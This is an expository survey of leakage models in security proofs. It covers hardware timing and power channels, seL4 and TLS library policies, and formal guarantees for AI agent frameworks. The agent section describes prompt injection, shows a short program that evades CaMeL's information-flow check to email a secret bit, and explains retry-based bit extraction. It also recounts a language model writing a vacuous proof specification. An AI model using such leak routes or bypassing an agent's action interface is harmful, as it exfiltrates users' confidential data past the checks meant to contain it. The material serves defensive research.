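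Lau and colleagues criticize Parfait for covering only specific programs on specific processors, without a general plan for developing the parts separately. Their 2026 work on Granite narrows the disagreement because its final theorem does not depend on the contract being right. This answers the original objection to leakage models, at least for designs that researchers can verify. As recently as 2024, Athalye and colleagues wrote that nobody had used leakage models to verify a complete system from top to bottom.

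The remaining question is mostly one of effort. Chroniton needs little human work but up to a day of computing for each program and processor. Granite required a long proof about one processor, after which checking a program was quick. A company that makes a single-purpose device may find the direct proof less work. Only contracts currently make it possible to prove a theorem for a library that has to run on many chips.

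### Equal cycles, unequal time

All of these proofs count time in clock cycles, but an attacker across a network measures it in seconds. If a program takes N cycles and the processor runs at frequency fᵢ during cycle i, the elapsed time is

$$t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{f_i}$$

Modern processors change their clock frequency while they run, partly to limit power consumption. Power consumption depends on the data being processed, because a circuit uses more energy when more of its bits change. The data can therefore influence the frequency, which determines how long each cycle lasts.

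For example, suppose a program always takes three billion cycles. If one key lets the processor run at 3.0 GHz and another slows it to 2.9 GHz, the program takes 1 second with the first key and about 1.034 seconds with the second. (We chose these numbers for simplicity, and real differences may be much smaller.) Chroniton would correctly report a constant cycle count.

Hertzbleed, a 2022 attack, exploits this effect on Intel and AMD processors. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, explains that Hertzbleed turns a power side-channel attack into a remote timing attack and works even against highly optimized constant-time code. The attacker needs no measuring equipment near the chip.

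Chroniton explicitly excludes Hertzbleed. On a device with a fixed frequency f, the formula reduces to t = N/f, so equal cycle counts give equal times. This is another reason the method suits simple security chips better than servers.

### The probing model

An attacker with physical access can measure power consumption. If we extended the leakage model L to cover this, no program that uses a secret would pass, because nearly every value in a processor affects its power consumption. Designers therefore use a different defence, called masking, and a different definition of security.

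Masking splits each secret into random pieces called shares. For a secret bit x, the program picks a random bit r and stores

$$x_0 = r, \qquad x_1 = x \oplus r$$

where ⊕ is exclusive or. If x is 0, the two shares are 00 or 11 with equal probability, and if x is 1, they are 01 or 10. Either share alone is 0 half the time whatever x is, but both together give x. The program then does all its calculations on shares and never puts x back together.

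In the probing model, which Ishai, Sahai and Wagner introduced in 2003, the observer picks up to t intermediate values of the computation and reads them exactly. A program is t-probing secure if, for every such set e of observations,

$$I(x;\ \text{pub},\ e) = 0$$

Here pub is the public data, and I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when the secret is statistically independent of what the observer sees. Unlike noninterference, this condition allows two runs to look different, as long as the probabilities of what the observer sees are the same for every secret. To withstand t probes, a program needs at least t + 1 shares.

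Haring, Hadžić and Bloem, in *Closing the Gap*, distinguish three assumptions about what one probe on a logic gate shows:

| Type of leakage | What the probe shows |
|---|---|
| Value | the gate's output at the end of the cycle |
| Transition | the output at the end of this cycle and of the one before |
| Glitch | in the usual approximation, every register and input that feeds the gate |

Transitions matter because a gate uses most of its power when its output changes. Suppose the program writes x₁ into a register that holds x₀. The register's content changes exactly when x is 1, so a single transition probe reveals the secret even though the program never computes it.

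A glitch is a brief change in a gate's output within a clock cycle. Signals reach the gate at slightly different times, so its output may switch back and forth before it settles, and every switch uses power.

### Power contracts and glitches

In 2022, Roderick Bloem and colleagues extended leakage contracts to power consumption. Their power contracts list, for each instruction, the combinations of values that one probe may reveal. The proof about the processor has to show that the leakage λ of every gate follows from a single entry c in the contract's list:

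$$\lambda = f(c) \quad \text{for some function } f$$

Each probe must correspond to a single entry because the number of probes is limited. If a gate could combine two entries, an observer with t probes could learn as much as 2t entries contain, and a proof for t probes would not be enough. When each probe corresponds to one entry, the observer's t readings are a function of t entries. The readings therefore contain no more information about x than those entries do, so a program that is t-probing secure under the contract is also t-probing secure on the processor.

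These contracts covered transitions but not glitches. Haring and colleagues added glitches in 2024 and wrote a contract for Ibex without changing the processor.

Their main difficulty was the circuit that reads a register. It selects the register by its number, and each wire carries one binary digit of that number. When the number changes from one instruction to the next, the wires do not all switch at once, so the circuit may briefly select other registers. If h digits change, the contents of up to 2ʰ registers can mix.

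Suppose the two shares of a secret are in registers 4 and 7 (100 and 111 in binary). One instruction reads register 5 (101) and the next reads register 6 (110). The last two digits change, so the values of registers 4, 5, 6 and 7 can all affect the power consumption in the same cycle. One probe may then reveal both shares, although neither instruction reads them.

The usual approximation would be too pessimistic here, because reading one register would count as revealing all of them. Masked programs need to keep several shares in registers at once, so hardly any efficient program would pass. Haring and colleagues therefore looked at how individual gates behave. If one input of an AND gate stays at 0 for the whole cycle, the output also stays at 0, so glitches on the other input go no further. In the example, this keeps registers 1, 2 and 3 out of the mixture.

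Haring and colleagues tested 12 masked programs, from a simple exclusive or to part of AES. The programs' developers had designed them for contracts without glitches, and all 12 were insecure under the new contract. Haring and colleagues then repaired the programs, sometimes with extra instructions, and verified the results. The experiment shows that a proof for one type of leakage may give little assurance about another, but it does not show that anyone could attack the original programs in practice, because it used a model and not a physical chip.

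The experiment also gives some evidence on whether contracts save time. Verifying Ibex against the contract took 12.1 hours. Checking the part of AES against the contract then took 15.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 hours for Coco, a tool that checks software directly against the gates. At that rate, using the contract takes less total time once four programs of this size have been checked. But much of the gain comes from treating whole words as units. When Haring and colleagues tracked individual bits, which is closer to Coco's method, the check took 3.8 hours, and it would take about 40 programs to make up for the 12.1 hours.

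### What disappears on the way down

A sceptic could object that each of these methods only moves the assumption to a lower level. The table lists the main assumptions at each stage. All the hardware proofs also assume that the manufactured chip matches its design and that the proof tools work.

| What the proof covers | What it no longer has to assume | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Program under a leakage model | – | the model lists all the processor's leaks |
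| Program and processor, with a contract in between (Granite) | that the contract is complete for timing | the observer sees only the external wires in each cycle; memory timing does not depend on stored values |
| One program on one circuit (Chroniton) | any leakage model for instructions | the observer sees only the number of cycles; the program starts in the expected state |
| A complete HSM (Parfait) | that secrets affect only timing, or that outputs are free of secrets | the observer sees only the external wires in each cycle; the specification allows no harmful output |
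| Masked program and gates (power contract) | that power consumption and events within a cycle reveal nothing | the observer has at most t probes; the masks are random; the description of glitches is complete |

Contrary to the objection, some assumptions do disappear. Once the circuit is part of the proof, the tool can check from the design how long a multiplication takes. Chroniton also analyses the compiled program, so it covers any branch the compiler has added. Assumptions of these kinds failed in the attacks on Kyber, where a division and a compiled branch leaked the key.

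The objection is right that no proof about a processor's design can establish what an attacker's instruments measure, because the design doesn't include those instruments. When Haring and colleagues assumed an observer who also sees glitches, the 2022 results no longer applied, although they found no mistake in the proofs. Their new model has a similar limit, since it describes how signals pass through gates but not how neighbouring wires might affect each other electrically.

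A proof at a lower level does not always give a stronger guarantee, either. The timing proofs hold however often the attacker repeats a measurement and however many of the listed wires the attacker watches. The power proof holds only up to t probes, because an observer who could read every gate would see all the shares.

Still, an assumption about gates is easier to justify than one about instructions. The rule that a constant 0 stops glitches at an AND gate applies to every chip with gates of that type, while multiplication time can vary between processors. Researchers can also check a model's predictions against measurements. Gourjon wrote a detailed leakage model for two Arm Cortex-M0+ microcontrollers, verified a masked component of the cipher PRESENT against it, and then measured the chips' physical leakage. The measurements indicated that verification reliably predicts practical security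 if the leakage model is good enough.

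## What a leakage model leaves unsaid

A leakage model consists of a finite list of what the observer sees and a completeness assumption, which is the claim that the observer sees nothing else. Authors usually write out the list in detail but leave the assumption unstated, much as a railway timetable lists trains at 10:05 and 10:35 and leaves passengers to infer that there is none at 10:15.

To write the assumption down, let R(σ) stand for everything that the real observer can detect about a run that starts in σ. A proof under L protects the secret from this observer if any two runs of the program with the same public data and the same initial hardware state satisfy

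$$L^*(\sigma) = L^*(\sigma') \;\Longrightarrow\; R(\sigma) = R(\sigma')$$

This has the same form as contract satisfaction, with R in place of Atk. A theorem can refer to Atk because someone has defined it as a function. But nobody has defined R, which includes every detectable physical quantity that varies with the computation, even those nobody has thought of measuring. No proof can therefore establish the assumption, although one experiment can refute it.

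A quantity that a leakage model does not list is harmless if the observer cannot detect it, or if the public data and the listed observations already determine it. The address-trace model, for example, covers cache banks without listing them because an address determines its bank, but it does not cover the divisor of a slow division.

### Three kinds of omission

Authors can explicitly exclude a variable from a proof. The developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 excluded timing when they proved that the kernel keeps programs' data apart, so a timing attack on seL4 would not contradict their theorem.

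Authors can also leave out a known variable and rely on the completeness assumption to cover it. For example, Intel's scatter-gather model left out cache banks, which CacheBleed later exploited.

Finally, a leakage model can omit a variable because the people who wrote it didn't know the variable existed. For example, Nemati and colleagues discovered undocumented early eviction of cache lines on the Cortex-A53.

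Someone reading a model can recognize only the exclusions it names. The text mentions neither cache banks nor early eviction, and the difference between them is what people knew at the time. What people know also changes. Athalye and colleagues could exclude Hertzbleed by name in 2023 because other researchers had published it the year before.

The seL4 developers are unusual in stating the completeness assumption itself, which *What the Proofs Assume* lists alongside assumptions about assembly code, start-up code and devices that access memory directly. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels, and the developers add, "We know this not to be the case". They explain that the proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

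### Timing in the seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the machine and separates the other programs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved a form of noninterference for its 8,830 lines of C code. An administrator divides the system into partitions and specifies which may send information to which, and the theorem excludes all other flows that the model can represent.

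The threat model is pessimistic in most respects. It assumes that every program that runs after start-up is malicious, cooperates with the others, and knows the code and configuration of the whole system. These programs may execute any instructions and call the kernel in any way. But Murray and colleagues exclude timing channels in both the introduction and the threat model, and leave them to other techniques. They argue that on ordinary hardware one can at best reduce how much information these channels carry.

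Murray and colleagues also describe one of these channels. The kernel runs each partition for a fixed slice of time, but it can't respond to the timer while it is carrying out certain requests. A partition that makes such a request just before its slice ends therefore delays the next partition, and it could signal a bit by choosing whether to make the request. The kernel could refuse requests near the end of a slice. They left the choice of remedy open because the right balance between speed and leakage depends on where the system is used.

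Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser proposed a general remedy in *Time Protection* (2018). The operating system has to either give each partition its own share of every hardware component whose state affects timing, or reset the component before switching partitions. After a reset it also has to wait until a fixed time, because how long the reset takes can depend on what the previous partition did. Large caches can be divided, but first-level caches and branch predictors have to be reset.

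The hardware does not always allow this. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that Ge tested x86 and two Arm platforms and found no instruction for resetting many of these components. Some could not be switched off either, so the operating system could not close those channels. A RISC-V platform developed with ETH Zürich now has the missing features, including an instruction that resets the state inside the core and then waits until a set time.

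The corresponding proof is unfinished. In 2023, *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* defined time protection and proved it for a generic model of an operating system. To extend this to seL4, researchers added a set to the kernel's abstract specification to record which memory addresses the kernel has touched, and they wanted to prove that these addresses always belong to the current partition. But many of the existing seL4 proofs depend on certain operations changing nothing, and the new set changed more than 125 times. In September 2026, Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the group had fixed some breakages but more than 685 remained. He presented this approach of adding a set as the "originally planned" one.

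Even a proof about the specification would not be enough, because the C code touches addresses that the specification leaves out. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on extending the result to the C code. seL4 still has no complete theorem about timing, thirteen years after Murray and colleagues excluded it.

### How OpenSSL and BoringSSL state their limits

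OpenSSL's developers list attacks. The current version of OpenSSL's *Security Policy* names six classes against which they do not consider the library secure:

- side channels on the same physical system
- flaws in the processor or other hardware
- faults that an attacker induces physically
- physical observation, such as measuring power consumption
- attacks that only disable the command-line program
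- misuse of functions that applications should not expose to attackers

The project may still fix such problems, but it does not issue them CVEs, the identifiers used in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An earlier version listed only the first four classes and promised work towards making same-system attacks very hard. The current version omits that promise. In 2022, OpenSSL applied the exclusion to several potential Spectre attacks. Its technical committee thought some might be exploitable but decided not to change the code.

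BoringSSL's developers describe the code instead. In a 2019 reply that Brumley later made public, they said that the instructions executed and memory locations accessed should not depend on the contents of a secret. They explicitly excluded physical side channels.

OpenSSL's and BoringSSL's policies leave out different things. OpenSSL's excludes an attacker who watches the cache on the same machine, but BoringSSL's includes one. OpenSSL's list of exclusions does not include a multiplication whose time varies with the key by enough to measure over a network. BoringSSL's definition does not mention operands, so only the completeness assumption covers such a multiplication.

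Outsiders may reject an exclusion even when it is written down. Brumley describes a leak in OpenSSL's signature code on PowerPC processors, CVE-2025-27587. The timings for different secret values overlap so much that it remains unclear how to separate them. MITRE treated the leak as a vulnerability and issued the CVE, although OpenSSL usually manages its own CVEs. OpenSSL disputed that classification because its written policy excludes such cases.

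### Private keys with missing zeros

A private key in elliptic-curve cryptography is a large secret number. For the common curve P-384, the standard file format stores it in exactly 48 bytes, padded with leading zeros if the number is small. Some old software left out those zeros. A program that loads a shortened key processes fewer bytes, so the loading time can reveal the key's length and thus how many leading bytes are zero.

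Brumley measured this leak in OpenSSL and BoringSSL by generating P-384 keys with 33 different lengths, from 128 to 384 bits, and timing each library as it loaded every key from memory 1,000 times. He ran the tests on an Intel i5-7500T processor at a fixed frequency. He also modified BoringSSL to load a fixed, full-length key in a second thread at the same time and wait for both loads to finish.

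| Measurement | OpenSSL | BoringSSL | BoringSSL, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the length in one timing | 0.0031 bits | 0.6104 bits | 0.0055 bits |
| Separation between full-length and shorter keys (Cohen's d) | 0.098 | 1.11 | 0.008 |
| Timings needed for a probability above 0.5 | about 1,000 | about 10 | about 100,000 |
| Timings needed for a probability above 0.999 | about 10,000 | about 50 | about 1,000,000 |

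If 33 lengths were equally common, knowing the length exactly would give log₂ 33, or about 5, bits of information. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Two bell curves with a d of 1.11 would share more than half their area, although Brumley describes the BoringSSL distributions as barely overlapping.

The last two rows use the fact that only about one random key in 256 has a leading zero byte. An attacker should think a key is probably short only if the timings favour that conclusion by more than 255 to 1. For a probability of 0.999, the timings have to favour it by about 255,000 to 1.

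One timing reveals about 200 times as much in BoringSSL as in OpenSSL, which is closer to two orders of magnitude than to the "several" in Brumley's abstract. The leak is still of little use. If one leading byte is zero, the attacker learns eight bits of the key, and further measurements add certainty but no new bits. An attacker with a method that works only on short keys could try it on every key without timing anything and succeed on about one in 256. Brumley knows of no exploit and sees "little to no practical relevance" in the leak.

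The result matters more as an example of where leaks occur. Most constant-time models cover only the cryptographic arithmetic, but the length of a stored key depends on the file format and the program that wrote the file. Brumley found the same pattern in other specifications. Versions of TLS before 1.3 require certain key exchanges to strip leading zeros from a shared secret, which the Raccoon attack exploited in several libraries that shared no code. Five libraries also leaked parts of RSA keys because they used a lookup table to decode the text in key files. BoringSSL had removed that leak from its decoder in 2017, before anyone published an attack.

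This time its developers did not change the code. In the mailing-list discussion *BoringSSL private key loading is not constant time*, Benjamin (2025) argued that the shortened keys are invalid and that no decoder can hide their length. An application has to put the key into memory before it calls the library, and the address trace of that step already reveals the key's length. He blamed the software that shortened the key. BoringSSL accepts such keys only because some may still be in use.

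As Brumley reports it, the developers later clarified that they mean constant time for inputs of fixed width. This changes which pairs of runs the definition compares. If |k| is the length of the stored key in bytes, two runs now count as having the same public data only if

$$|k| = |k'|$$

A 47-byte key and a 48-byte key then never form a pair, so the difference in their loading times cannot violate the definition. The policy, which separates public from secret data, can therefore contain omissions, as L can.

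Benjamin's argument is correct for an observer who sees every address. Brumley had in mind a weaker observer who can only measure how long loading takes. Against that observer, the modified version raises the number of timings needed for near-certainty from 50 to a million, although it still leaks under the address-trace model. Brumley objects to rejecting a useful defence for failing to meet a stricter definition.

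Brumley concludes that every relaxation of the address-trace rule, including the OpenSSL and BoringSSL policies, was eventually exploited. "Exploited" is too strong for BoringSSL, where the evidence is this leak. For OpenSSL, most of his examples are attacks that the policy excludes or leaks that nobody knows how to use remotely. One of them, LadderLeak, needs local access and about 8.6 billion signatures. His table also lists failures of the unrelaxed rule, caused by compilers and by instructions with variable timing. His evidence is a good reason not to relax the rule, but following the rule has not been sufficient to prevent leaks.

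### Leakage as protocol messages

Proofs about cryptographic protocols usually assume a different observer, the Dolev-Yao attacker. This attacker can read, change and send any message on the network, but cannot break the encryption or access the computers at either end. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati, 2026) added a leakage model by treating each leaked observation as another message the attacker receives.

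One of their case studies is a protocol for reading electronic passports. The passport checks whether an incoming message carries a valid tag, which only someone with the right key can compute. In simplified form, the model of this step is

```
send (tag is valid)
if tag is valid then
    send 0xac; continue
else
    send 0x200; stop
```

The numbers in the added messages are the addresses of the instructions that run next. Suppose an attacker records a message meant for one passport and later replays it to a passport whose owner is unknown. The message's tag is valid only if the two passports are the same. An attacker on the network can't see the result of this check, because the program stops without a reply whether the tag is wrong or the message is old. The added messages reveal the result, so the attacker can recognize the passport. The method reproduced a weakness that was already known.

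Nasrabadi and colleagues also used the method to find a new attack on WhatsApp Desktop. They extracted a model from the program's machine code of how it sets up a conversation, then used an automatic checker to test whether an attacker could tell a first-time contact from an existing one. An attacker who runs a program on the victim's computer and watches the instruction cache can tell them apart and gradually work out whom the victim knows. The researchers reported the problem to Meta in March 2025, and Meta confirmed it.

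They proved forward secrecy for the same application in a model without leakage. This property protects earlier messages if an attacker later obtains the keys. The two results are consistent because they concern different observers and different secrets. A constant-time proof about the encryption code would not have prevented the privacy attack either, because such a proof treats keys and messages as secret, and the secret in this attack is whether two people have been in contact.

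The study has its own omissions, some of them stated. Nasrabadi and colleagues do not model every hardware channel, and they include only one kind of speculation, branch misprediction. They replace calls to cryptographic libraries with idealized operations. They also selected the relevant part of WhatsApp by hand, and the checker considers only a limited number of sessions. It may therefore miss a difference that lies outside these limits.

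### Whether a stated model is easier to correct

The developers of seL4 argue that a list of assumptions makes a system less work to trust, because reviewers can check a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. By the same reasoning, failures should be easier to find and repair if the leakage model is written down.

Part of this is almost true by definition, because without a written claim, researchers can find a leak but cannot show that it violates anything.

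There is also good evidence that a boundary helps people decide where to look. Brumley finds operations on secrets that a specification requires outside the modelled code, studies how libraries implement them, and then measures. Nasrabadi and colleagues added hardware leakage to a model that lacked it. Proofs can help in the same way. Lau and colleagues found the missing mtvec clause because they could not complete their proof. Murray and colleagues found that seL4 partitions could affect each other in unexpected ways, for instance when one deletes an access right, and they restricted how the kernel may be configured.

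Kocher discovered timing attacks before anyone had written a leakage model for them to violate, and the cache attacks of 2005 did not depend on one. A written model helps researchers search for leaks systematically, but the evidence does not show how many they would have missed without it.

The case that a written model makes repair easier is weaker. Lau and colleagues could add a clause to their contract and finish the proof, but addressing seL4's timing exclusion has taken years of work on both hardware and proofs. A written model also lets developers narrow the claim instead of changing the program, as BoringSSL's did. Users then know better what the developers promise, but the program still loads keys exactly as before. Brumley's paper ends with a joke about a mathematician who meets a requirement to fence in sheep by redefining which side of the fence is outside.

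### Whether labels hide the condition

"Constant-time" is a short name for a conditional claim, and critics worry that users remember the name and forget the condition. This worry is justified only if the name is ambiguous or incomplete, people read it as an unconditional claim, and they make worse decisions as a result.

Researchers and developers use "constant time" to mean different things. When Brumley announced the key-loading leak in October 2025, he used the term to mean that loading time should not depend on the bits of the key. BoringSSL's developers meant a property of the address trace, which they later limited to inputs of fixed width. Brumley complained that they were using their own definition instead of the one researchers had used since 2004.

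A reference to a published model can be just as misleading. The *Threat Model* for Botan, another cryptographic library, cites Molnar and colleagues' program-counter model as its basic threat model, but then describes an attacker on the same processor who can use the cache. Such an attacker could exploit secret-dependent table lookups, which the program-counter model permits, so a reader who followed only the reference would expect too little protection.

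In the discussion of the leak, people also read a conditional claim as an unconditional one. Gutmann wrote that BoringSSL's developers had claimed to have no timing side channels, and Benjamin replied that he didn't think they had ever claimed that. Another participant, Alex Gaynor, thought any such claim must come with an implicit threat model, and Gutmann responded that it would have been better to make it explicit. If specialists disagree about what a project has promised, ordinary users may well misunderstand it too, though one conversation among a few experts does not measure what ordinary users believe.

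The evidence that labels cause harm is indirect. Someone lost track of a condition when code written for the program-counter model moved to processors with caches, and again when Kyber's developers relied on the compiler to remove a division. But it is hard to tell whether a label caused either mistake, because the developers may never have known about the condition, or may have known about it and expected it to hold.

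A project can keep the label and still reduce the risk by stating the condition where it matters. In the same discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer suggested that a library should print a warning when it loads a shortened key, explaining that information about the key has unavoidably leaked and that the user should replace it.

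## Observer models in proofs about AI agents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program, called an agent framework, that carries out the model's requests, such as reading a file or sending an email, and returns the results. Researchers cannot prove which requests a large language model will output, but a framework is ordinary code, so they can prove how it will respond to them. Like the proofs about cryptographic code, these proofs hold only for a particular list of events.

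### A model that may ask for anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the core of PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program, called a workflow, is a graph. Each node does one task and emits an action, and the framework follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node.

The proof makes no assumption about how the language model behaves. In Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, Moon and Varshney represent the model as a procedure that has no body and returns a value of a fixed type called Action. The proof must hold for every value of that type, so it also covers a model that is mistaken, manipulated or malicious. Verification researchers call such a procedure a havoc oracle.

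The Action type has four variants, and the policy restricts three kinds of event:

- The framework may read a file only if it is inside a chosen workspace folder.
- It may call a tool only if the tool is on a list of allowed tools.
- It may take another step only while the number of steps is below a fixed limit.

If the model requests a file outside the folder, the framework has to reject the request, and the trace then contains an event with no effect.

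To state the theorem, let s be the state before a step, a the model's action, e the event the framework emits, and s′ the state afterwards. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if the step is allowed. There are two state machines, an abstract one called M and a more detailed one called I that describes how the framework operates. The theorem has two premises:

1. Every step of every run of M satisfies its policy Π_M, whatever actions the model emits.
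2. I refines M. The two machines start in matching states, and every step of I from a matching state has a counterpart in M with the same action, a matching event and a matching state afterwards. If the step of M satisfies Π_M, the step of I satisfies Π_I.

It follows that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i of a run of I,

$$\Pi_I(s_i,\ a_i,\ e_i,\ s_{i+1})$$

For any run of I, the proof builds the matching run of M step by step, using the same actions. This is the simulation technique from compiler verification. Dafny checked the proof and compiled the verified program to Python.

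Unlike noninterference, this property concerns single runs and does not involve secrets. It also needs no world model (a formal description of the environment), because it restricts the agent's actions without requiring a prediction of their consequences.

### Effect exclusivity

The theorem covers only events in the state machine. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the Action interface and corresponds to a modelled event. Leakage models rely on a corresponding completeness assumption about what the observer sees.

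Moon and Varshney list many ways the assumption can fail, including direct Python calls, file or network access that bypasses the framework, and bugs in the operating system. The detailed state machine also leaves out concurrency, side channels, timing and hardware behaviour, so no proof connects it to the running program in those respects. They compare this to the exclusion of hardware faults from the original seL4 proof.

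Engineers can do more to make effect exclusivity true than they can for most leakage models. For instance, they can put the agent in a sandbox with no network connection of its own, which Moon and Varshney recommend combining with the proof. Moon and Varshney also fed the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. But this test covered only recorded events, so it could not have detected an effect that went unrecorded.

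They argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already covers every possible action, but it is less clear for effect exclusivity, because a more capable model may be better at finding a bug that lets it bypass the interface.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the allowed tools can run any shell command, a proof that the agent calls only allowed tools rules out very little. The method does not cover properties of content, such as whether the agent tells the truth.

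### An empty list that passed every check

Language models wrote most of the specification and proof. This creates a risk that the model will look at the code and write a safety property that merely describes what the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore added an information barrier, which hides the code from the model while it writes the safety property. They also required each specification to pass three checks before the final verification:

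- Dafny can parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- The proof fails if someone removes its main content.
- The proof fails if someone adds a plausible mistake.

The four test runs covered two workflows, each with and without the barrier. One workflow reads files, and the other looks up documents to answer questions. All the specifications passed the three checks and Dafny verified every path, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds each.

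One of these successes was empty. The document workflow keeps a list called docs_read and is supposed to add only documents from an approved list. But the template for safety properties, which people had written in advance, had no field for documents. It had a field for tool calls, with the condition

$$\forall x \in \text{tool\_calls}:\quad x \in \text{allowed\_tools}$$

With the barrier in place, the language model used tool_calls to represent the documents, so the condition required every document to be on the approved list, despite the misleading name. Without the barrier, the model could see that the workflow had no such tool calls, so it specified that tool_calls never changes. Because tool_calls then stayed empty, the condition on its members was always true. The proof would have succeeded even if a bug had let the workflow read an unapproved payroll file.

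A leakage model that reveals nothing has the same defect. The second check was supposed to catch empty specifications, but it tested a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney call this a problem of template fitness and propose also checking that each list in the safety condition can contain something during a run. That check would have caught this case, but it would miss a workflow that both calls tools and reads documents, because tool_calls would then have entries while the documents still had no field.

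### Secrets in permitted actions

The PocketFlow policy does not protect confidential data. Suppose an agent has read a secret file in its workspace and may call either of two harmless tools. Through its choice, it can reveal one bit per call to anyone who sees which tool it uses, much as Lampson's service signalled with file locks, even though every event satisfies the policy. To rule this out, a designer has to track where information goes.

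Most work of this kind responds to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, such as an email. One prominent design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed this work from Google DeepMind after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress.

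CaMeL uses two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the first reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second extracts information from untrusted data but cannot instruct the first. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against a policy. The design therefore guards against an observer who receives what the tools send out.

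CaMeL has no theorem about what this observer can learn. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL's developers themselves call formalization a "crucial direction" for further work, and they give two examples of leaks. In the first, an attacker wants to know whether an account balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks a plan that sends an email directly inside an if statement that tests the balance. But the following program, which has the structure that Garby and colleagues describe, gets around the check:

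```
rich := true
tmp := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send email to attacker
```

If the balance is high, tmp becomes false and receives a secret label. The program then skips the assignment to rich, so rich stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out. The interpreter does not detect this leak because it follows only one run at a time, like the monitor in the first section's example with the secret bit h.

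The second leak is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks information. Whether the policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. Most information-flow systems tolerate a single leaked bit. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, so an attacker can repeat the process and extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

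Tallam and Miller (2025) discuss three further channels in *Operationalizing CaMeL*: how often a loop runs, whether an error occurs, and how long the plan takes. For example, if a secret number sets how many times a plan fetches a web page, the website's owner can learn that number by counting the requests. They recommend limits on loops, uniform handling of errors and constant-time operations. They support their argument with examples and earlier attacks on other systems, but report no measurements of CaMeL.

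Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that generate and run code. Because language models respond randomly, the theorem compares the probabilities of possible results rather than individual results. The theorem is also termination-insensitive, so it permits leaks like the one in Chong's example of a loop that may run forever.

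### What FIDES promises

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines its observer more exactly. It presents FIDES, a design from Microsoft that labels all the data an agent handles for confidentiality and trust. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may receive a text that combines them. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

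Costa and colleagues claim a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Let d be the stored data that tools read and write, and let d =_L d′ mean that two versions of it have the same public parts. A run makes a series of tool calls, whose combined effect on the data is a function g. Explicit secrecy requires that for every such g,

$$d =_L d' \;\Longrightarrow\; g(d) =_L g(d')$$

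The definition takes the function g from the run that starts with d and applies the same g to d′. Under noninterference, the second run could make its own tool calls, with an effect g′, and g(d) =_L g′(d′) would have to hold.

Suppose an agent looks up a secret salary and posts "A" on a public page if it is above 100,000, and "B" otherwise. For a salary of 120,000, g is the operation "post A", which gives the same public page whatever the salary is. The agent therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, although anyone who reads the page learns whether the salary is above 100,000. A tool that copied the salary to the page would violate the property, because copying produces different pages for different salaries.

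The observer in this definition sees everything the agent writes to public data but learns nothing from which tools it chose to call. Costa and colleagues state this limitation and explain why they accept it. Noninterference would essentially forbid an agent to use any tool that might write public data once it has used one that might read secrets. They also write that side channels such as timing and the length of network packets are "outside the model". (Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but the 2025 paper claims only explicit secrecy.)

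FIDES can also relax its own rules. The planner can ask an isolated language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may accept the answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because it carries only one bit. Ten such answers can carry ten bits, so a designer who uses this option has to consider how often the agent asks. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor looking at one run cannot tell such an intended exception from a real leak.

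Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. (These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the policy allowed.) The attacks in AgentDojo try to make an agent carry out a forbidden task, so the result is good evidence that FIDES with policy checks protects against that threat. It gives no evidence about what an observer could infer from the order or timing of tool calls.

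### Timing inside and outside the model

*PerMIT* (2026), a set of machine-checked theorems about the memory of AI agents, treats side channels one at a time and gives each a status. If the memory has a size limit, for example, an error message could reveal how much the system has stored. The paper counts this channel as closed, provided whoever runs the system follows a stated policy.

The proof leaves out only one part of the timing channel, the delay that an outside party measures. The agent's interface provides no clock, and if the agent asks a tool for the time, the proof treats the answer like any other tool output. This is more useful than a general remark that timing is out of scope, because a reader can tell which attacks the theorem still covers.

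*Mirage* (2026) includes timing in what the observer sees. It concerns a cache in which a chatbot service keeps intermediate results for the beginnings of earlier prompts. If a new prompt starts the same way as someone else's, the reply begins sooner, which can reveal what the other person wrote. The observer in this work sees the delay before the first token (a word or part of a word) and every gap between later tokens:

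$$T = (o_1,\ g_2,\ g_3,\ \dots,\ g_n)$$

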